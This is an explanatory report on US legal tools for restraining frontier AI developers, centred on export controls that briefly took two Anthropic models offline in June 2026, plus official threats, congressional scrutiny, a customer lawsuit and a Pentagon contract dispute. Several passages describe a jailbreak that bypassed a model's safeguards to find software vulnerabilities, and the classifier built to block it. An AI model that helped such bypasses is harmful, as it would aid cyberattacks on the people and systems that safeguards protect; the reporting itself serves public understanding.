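# How the US government could restrain frontier AI development: threats, legal tools and formal regulation

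## What does a government threat to AI developers consist of?

No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are subject mainly to voluntary federal commitments and a few binding state laws, according to Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 survey of frontier AI law. Federal officials hold older powers over exports, defence supply, procurement and fraud, and some now say openly that they will use them. The plainest such statement came from Emil Michael, the under secretary of war and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He told the technology news site The Information that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with it (*Pentagon's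 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, 19 October 2026).

Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, and handles its relations with developers. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible way to pressure developers. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that when interviewers asked whether such controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were. SBS News in South Korea reported that he listed several options, including limits on exporting a technology that might benefit an adversary, full export controls, and limits on the use of software by foreign nationals.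 He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

He did not say what counts as cooperation, which might mean reporting an accident, handing over a model for tests, or withdrawing a product after a phone call from an official. He also set no clear threshold for action, promising only that the president would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". He did not say who would decide whether an issue was real, on what evidence, or whether the company could respond before it was sanctioned.

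Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was scornful of companies that ask the government to stop them so that a rival does not reach a dangerous capability first, comparing them to a drunk driver who wants somebody else to stop the car. In September he had said that companies could pause voluntarily, and that he preferred enforcing existing law after something goes wrong to setting European-style rules in advance, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. On 4 November he promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers and said that without a clear framework "535 legislators" might write a regulation that killed the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

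The comparison with the driver is only partly fair. A driver who pulls over ends the danger he poses, but when one developer stops, its competitors carry on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that argument for legislation on 30 November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quoted him and reported that Anthropic had itself slowed down, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Michael's suspicion of the companies' motives has support inside the administration, though. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot.

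### Demand, sanction, trigger and credibility

A threat is a statement by an official that a sanction will follow unless a company does, or stops doing, something. It has four parts. The demand is the conduct the official wants. The sanction is the loss the company will suffer otherwise. The triggering condition is the event that leads to the sanction, such as a refusal, a missed deadline, or the discovery of a jailbreak (a way for users to get around a model's safeguards). Credibility is the company's belief that the official has the power to impose the sanction and will do so despite the disadvantages to the government.

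Michael threatened a strong sanction but made a weak demand, because "cooperate" is too vague for a compliance department to carry out. His trigger is also wider than his demand, since a company might grant every official request and still suffer a jailbreak that somebody in Washington regards as a real issue. To show the threat was credible, he pointed to June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to take two models offline. Michael said the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model, but Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) noted that there was no independent confirmation of this timing.

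A little arithmetic shows why the vague demand matters. Let S be the company's loss from the sanction and C the cost of doing what the official wants. Let p₁ be the chance of the sanction if the company refuses, and p₀ the chance that the sanction comes even if it complies. A company that cares only about expected losses gives way when

(p₁ − p₀) × S > C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $50 million and the sanction would cost $1 billion. If refusing raises the chance of the sanction from 2% to 30%, it adds $280 million to the company's expected loss, so the company complies. But if nobody can tell what counts as compliance, a company that tries to comply might still face a 26% chance of the sanction. Refusing then adds only $40 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so the company refuses. A vague threat can make companies nervous about a wide range of conduct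 while giving them less reason to do any particular thing.

Officials also issue warnings, requests and orders, and it can be hard to tell whether a statement is one of these or a threat. A warning describes a consequence that existing law or events would bring anyway. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the Justice Department published such guidance on 3 December. The department said that it would prosecute misconduct under existing law, that the guidance created no new legal obligations, and that it would not act as a "general regulator". This was a warning, but it would become a threat if a prosecutor offered to scrutinize a company more or less closely depending on whether the company met a demand that is not in the law.

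A request carries no sanction, so a company may decline it, but in practice the company will consider what might happen if it does. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the federal scheme for reviewing new models before release as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. In October, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and added that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That sentence contains a demand and hints at a sanction without naming one.

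An order binds the company as soon as it takes effect, and disobeying it is itself illegal. In the June episode, the government went from request to order in about a day. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its model voluntarily before the administration imposed controls.

### Where a government could step in

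The force of a threat depends on which part of a developer's business the sanction can reach. Building a frontier model starts with chips and electricity. Since October 2022 US companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced computing chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explained. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that writes and enforces export rules, restricted these rentals. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units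 of Total Processing Performance, a measure of the chips' combined capacity. These rules apply to foreign customers and don't limit the chips that an American developer installs at home. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritise contracts, direct supplies and collect industrial information for national defence, comes closer to reaching the domestic supply.

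In the next stage, training, the developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes weights as the numbers that govern how the model processes information. The finished weights are in effect a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Amodei has suggested that Congress let the government block training runs as well as releases, and require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. His proposal implies that the executive branch's current power over training is at best doubtful.

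The developer's own staff then use the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, often well before any customer sees it. Axios reported that many of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the strongest models they have in-house are now too dangerous to release, so a model may matter a great deal without ever going on sale. Export law can restrict this internal use because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading developers as high as 70 percent, but many of these employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ordinary export rules do not treat as foreign persons. Lawfare's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the developers' engineers out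 of their own models is therefore overstated, though a developer that lost its remaining foreign-born engineers overnight would still struggle to work normally.

The Commerce Department's testing centre already examines frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers, according to Tech Policy Press. A government's options after release depend heavily on how the company releases the model. If it publishes the weights, people all over the world can copy them, and no order to the developer will bring the copies back.

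Most leading American models instead reach the public by remote access. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send their questions over the internet. The developer can switch that service off, so an official can demand a shutdown that the company is able to carry out the same day. Remote access also makes it hard to restrict only some customers. A developer barred from serving foreigners has to know every customer's nationality, and if it cannot check, it may have to shut everyone out. In a statement quoted by The Free Press, Anthropic gave that reason for disabling its models for all customers in June.

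Last, the government is a customer and can threaten to stop buying. In February 2026 President Trump posted that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (Fortune, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a supplier's products in covered federal procurement. Such measures reduce a developer's revenue and may deter other buyers, but they do not remove a model from the commercial market.

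| Stage | Tools that reach it | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Export licences for chips; DPA orders on supplies; blocks on foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), after a declared emergency | Chip licences do not cap a US developer's purchases for use at home |
| Training | DPA demands for information; deemed-export limits on foreign staff | No federal statute requires a licence to train |
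| Use inside the company | Deemed-export limits on foreign staff | Work by citizens and permanent residents |
| Release | Export controls on weights or foreign access; voluntary tests beforehand; prosecution or Federal Trade Commission action if the company breaks existing law | Weights that are already public |
| Remote access | Export controls on foreign users, by rule or by letter; IEEPA blocks on foreign transactions | Domestic users, if the developer can tell them apart |
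| Government customers | Supply-chain risk designation; contract terms; presidential instructions to agencies | Ordinary commercial sales |

The table helps explain how Michael and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, can both be right about the government's powers. Michael says that the government has many tools. Smith thought that officials were right to act on the security concern in June, but he said that they had found "only one regulatory tool" that they could use, an export control, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The executive branch has many powers, but it can use few of them against a commercial model within hours of its release, and the export control that officials chose works through the model's foreign users.

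### The forms that government action takes

The tools in the table also differ in who can use them and how quickly. A statute ranks highest, and only a statute can give an agency a new power over private companies. To enact one, Congress must pass a bill and either get the president's signature or override a veto. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. The bill has no legal effect until the Senate also passes it and it becomes law.

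Published rules rank below statutes. An agency writes them under a power that Congress has already granted, and they bind every company they cover. Agencies usually invite public comment first, though not for every rule. A published rule can also be quick. The BIS rule of November, for example, was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it has dealt with comments.

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and cannot impose a duty on a private company without it. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order during the Korean War. Many orders apply to the government itself. For example, NPR notes that the government has referred to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence"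 since Trump signed one such order in September 2026.

An agency can also write to a single company, as BIS does with an "is informed" letter, which tells the recipient that it needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and outsiders may not see it. Days after the June letter, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, was still guessing at its terms on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. He also thought it unclear how the export rules could together cover remote access. Such letters suit an emergency, but also worry lawyers, because the official who wants the result can draft one in an afternoon and competitors learn little from it about what the government will tolerate.

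Guidance, such as the Justice Department's December memo, explains how officials intend to apply the law but creates no new duties. Voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September, depend on the companies' consent. Any official can make a public statement in an interview, a post or a speech, and companies can legally ignore it. A statement can act as an order when the speaker commands the people he is addressing, as Trump did when he told the agencies to drop Anthropic. Michael does not command the developers, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, handles export licensing. His words could have consequences for a company under export law only if BIS issued a rule or letter that the statute authorized.

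## Can export controls take a model off the market?

Export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026. The legal theory behind the controls is doubtful, and no court has ruled on it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and that the government did not object.

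Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the government about Fable 5 two days after the release. Its researchers had found a way to prompt the model that bypassed some of its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision to block access soon afterwards (relayed in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

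Officials then spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. These times don't fit easily with Emil Michael's later claim that the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model, since the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter came. Michael could still be right if Anthropic gave its final refusal later in the afternoon, but Axios gives no time for a final refusal.

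Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times republished its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to release it to any "foreign person", even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

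Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted some of the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations named in an annex to his new letter and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed under control and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute requires anyone to seek such approval.

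By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Fortune (2026) reported that it would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. Some of these commitments continued existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

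### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks made the administration's case most forcefully, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model. He said the company refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" to Fox Business (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

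Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw in only one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. She thought the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

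These comparisons show what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but officials could also worry that someone more persistent might get more. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. A small hole in the safeguards might therefore matter a great deal if it led to a larger one.

Anthropic's answer is that it deliberately set the safeguard classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin between what users may ask and what would be dangerous. A minor jailbreak gets a user only into this margin. A universal jailbreak would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. If Anthropic is right, Amazon's finding is little evidence about whether users can get past the margin to dangerous requests. But Anthropic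 had also said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, and an official who believed that might not have wanted to wait for one.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests a government could apply here. An incremental-risk test considers whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than it already could with other tools. A capability test considers only whether the model has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is on the market. Anthropic argued from incremental risk. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is also an incremental-risk argument, but it concerns the model as a whole rather than the bypass.

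Some evidence supports the official's view. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, criticizes the government for not restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cites a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed it more often. Cody concludes that the order did little for security because a similar capability remained available, but a model that succeeds more often is also more useful to an attacker.

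The bypass itself looks minor on the published evidence. Anthropic ran the comparisons, had an obvious interest in the result, and gave Moussouris the report. But the government has published no technical finding to counter this evidence.

The two sides disagree less about the refusal than their language suggests. Anthropic did not take the models down when officials asked. It complains that they gave it 90 minutes and would not say what the threat was. That would be an unreasonable way to ask any company to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, unless officials had given their reasons during the hours of talks that morning. It is unclear from the two sides' accounts whether they had. Anthropic could also have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while it checked the report, which would have harmed the company much less than what followed.

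### How an "is informed" letter works

Most American products can be exported without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a 2018 statute on exports with both civilian and military uses, lets the Commerce Department require one. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list sensitive items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule added the weights of advanced models to this list, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, Fable 5 therefore faced no export restriction on the morning of 12 June 2026.

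An "is informed" letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fill such a gap for one company. Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS wrote to keep American items away from the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

1. BIS decides that there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in one of those countries. The item need not be on the control list, so long as it is subject to the EAR.
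2. BIS tells the company, by individual notice, which exports now need a licence.
3. The company must stop those exports or obtain a licence. Carrying on without one is unlawful under ECRA.
4. If the company applies, BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.
5. The requirement lasts until the government changes it. Anthropic got out by negotiating, and Lutnick ended the controls in stages.

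Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic named no customers and covered every foreign national. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

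### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Anthropic could have complied with a ban on serving foreign countries fairly easily. It was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, and it could have blocked more countries by location. Deemed exports were harder to prevent because they involve foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not use an internet address to distinguish a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago from an American customer there.

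Many people also use a model without dealing with its developer. Software companies build models into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. An American firm's coding tool might send Anthropic's model prompts from a contractor in Poland without Anthropic knowing who wrote them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for such indirect use, including systems that automatically switch to the newest model.

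The order took effect at once, so Anthropic had a few hours to find out the nationality of everyone using these connections and faced criminal penalties for mistakes. It turned the models off instead. Strictly speaking, this was the company's choice, since the order did not stop American citizens from using Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) remarks in passing that a shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the order's drawbacks visible to every customer. Still, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have built a reliable nationality check for so many users on a Friday night.

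After the partial easing on 26 June, the Commerce Department was in effect choosing Mythos 5's domestic customers under an export law. A US company that employed only American citizens had never needed Lutnick's permission to use the model, because serving it involved no export. But Anthropic set about restoring access for the organisations he had approved.

### What did Anthropic export?

An export licence requirement applies only if something is exported, and nobody downloaded Fable 5. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model by a foreigner.

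The weights fit most easily into the law, because giving them to a foreign person would probably count as releasing technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights could not justify cutting off a paying customer in France. It would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein thinks it might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

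Treating a model's dangerous answers as the export better fits what officials said they feared. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might itself be controlled technology, and it plainly reaches the user. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and not particular answers, and that he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build. The breadth of a ban on all foreign use is also a problem, because most people who use Fable 5 never ask about cyberattacks, and Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop those who do. To justify such a ban because of some possible answers, the government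 would have to show that the classifiers were inadequate, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

The broadest reading treats any remote use by a foreigner as an export. It is the only reading that matches what Lutnick ordered, and the hardest to defend. For foreigners inside the United States, it depends on what the EAR mean by "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

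To apply export controls to users abroad, the Commerce Department would have to say that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, although only the model's answers had left. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and Crowell & Moring (2026) still described this as the bureau's position in January.

The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to it might amount to a slow transfer of the technology.

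The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people can barely read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but it is laborious. Even so, the EAR treat releasing source code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, but not releasing object code. It would be strange to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because BIS wrote the exception for object code into its rules and has written none for AI models.

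Rozenshtein's view of the order's legal basis is closer to the essay's than their wording suggests. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" and the essay called the order's backing "novel and uncertain", but he also thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. His article appeared on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which legal authorities it cited. The essay was written with access to the letter, and the authorities cited there made the government's position look weaker.

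### The letter's two authorities

Lutnick cited both section 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), an ECRA provision on emerging technologies. Each might support part of what he did, but neither comfortably supports all of it.

Section 744.22 clearly allows an individual letter without public notice, but the risk must involve military intelligence in a listed country, such as China, Russia, Venezuela or Iran. Lutnick restricted access for people from every country, including close allies, and did not specify a military-intelligence use. The most natural defence is that a Chinese intelligence service could reach the model through a user in Germany or Brazil, so only a worldwide control would keep it out. This argument fits Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he said the department had evaluated "diversion risks". Hoefer mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos,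 which would fit section 744.22 much better than Amazon's jailbreak does. However, the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with it.

The ECRA provision has no such list of countries. In the U.S. Code, it tells the secretary to control technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That sounds like the letter to Anthropic. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires an interagency process with a chance for public comment. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) also read the act as requiring a regular interagency process. The Commerce Department could argue that an interim control is useful only if it can come before such a process ends. Under the plain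 wording, though, identification comes first, and there is no sign that anyone had identified Fable 5 this way three days after its release.

The EAR exempt published software, and the Harvard essay calls this exemption a plausible way out for Anthropic. That seems generous, because Anthropic offered the public a service and never published the model behind it. The exemption would be far more useful to a developer that had put its weights online. Section 4817 creates another difficulty for the government. IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and under section 4817 the secretary may not control technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains that limit. The essay discusses the IEEPA limit but says that the EAR lack it. If an AI model or its answers count as informational materials, which is an open question, the secretary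 could not control them under section 4817.

The government might have done better with other authorities. Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, so it has less need to identify an export. But it would face IEEPA's limit on regulating informational materials, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. BIS could also use section 744.6 of the EAR, which covers support that Americans give to certain foreign military and intelligence activities and can apply even when no controlled item is involved (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). That would avoid the argument about what Anthropic exported, but it could hardly justify a ban on every foreigner.

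### The questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the notice process for emerging technologies, what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before the order, what it would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, the day of the partial easing.

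Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered some of this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review of the kind a licence application gets, and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. This is a reasonable reading of section 744.22, but it does not show that the government had met the conditions of section 4817.

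Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, and he insisted that the government had evaluated the risks itself. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now CAISSI. Anthropic has said that researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An assessment made by the centre before the letter would help to show who is right, but Kessler did not describe one.

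Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models before release. Only Anthropic had received a letter, but by then the June letter was a threat to every developer.

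A court might have decided whether the threat was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model was informational material.

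Legion had sued as a customer, so it had little left to ask for once Anthropic restored access. It dropped the suit and the case was dismissed, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore did not settle whether remote access is an export. A short emergency order is hard to test in court partly because the government can lift it before a judge reaches the merits.

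### The bill that would settle the question of access

Congress could remove much of the doubt. The House passed Representative Lawler's bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic. The bill would give BIS power over "remote access", which it defines as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The secretary would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would seem to cover a foreign user who typed a prompt in San Francisco if the weights were on a server in Oregon, so BIS would no longer have to argue about whether the model's answer was a release.

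Supporters were mainly thinking of Chinese companies renting American chips. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a version in the Senate in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, says that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If the final law covered only rented computing infrastructure, it might not apply to a finished model such as Fable 5.

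The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and in November The Korea Times still described it as a bill that the House had passed. Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote access. The vote is some evidence for this, but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. It does show that the Commerce Department acted in June on a power that many in Congress thought they still had to give it.

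### What the controls left alone

Even a lawful control on foreign access would leave a developer free to train new models and use its existing ones internally. The June letter did not stop Anthropic from training a larger model, and the November chip rule, which concerns foreign customers, would not have stopped it either. Staff who were American citizens or permanent residents could keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to write software and help build the next model. The company's foreign employees lost access to both models, which would have hurt the company badly if it had lasted several months, but Lutnick let them use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later.

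The controls also worked only because Anthropic was running the model as a service. The weights stayed on the developer's servers, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline everywhere within about five hours of the letter. Cody argues that controlling software is futile, and recalls that officials tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but had to relax the rules once it became clear that they could not contain published mathematics. This is a good argument about code that anybody can copy, but it does not apply to a model served this way.

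Developers now have good reason to learn their customers' nationality, and within days Greenberg Traurig was advising companies to find out which of their users were foreign nationals. A developer that could check nationality reliably could respond to the next letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to sell to Americans. Export controls therefore give the government less power to take a model off the American market as developers get better at identifying their customers. The statutory power to block releases that Amodei has proposed would not have this limit, because it would not depend on who the customers were.

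## What pressure can defence and purchasing law apply?

In early 2026, the US government tried to use its buying power to change one AI developer's terms. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, so officials threatened to compel it to supply the models, and then tried to cut it off from the whole defence industry. Their aim was to let the armed forces use AI with fewer limits, not to slow AI development, but a government that did want a developer to slow down could use the same tools.

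### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side contests. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

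In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Emil Michael negotiated for the Pentagon, trading drafts by email with Dario Amodei from December to March. Amodei's objections were partly technical. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

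The Pentagon had a serious objection too. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that judges should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which it was always free to do.

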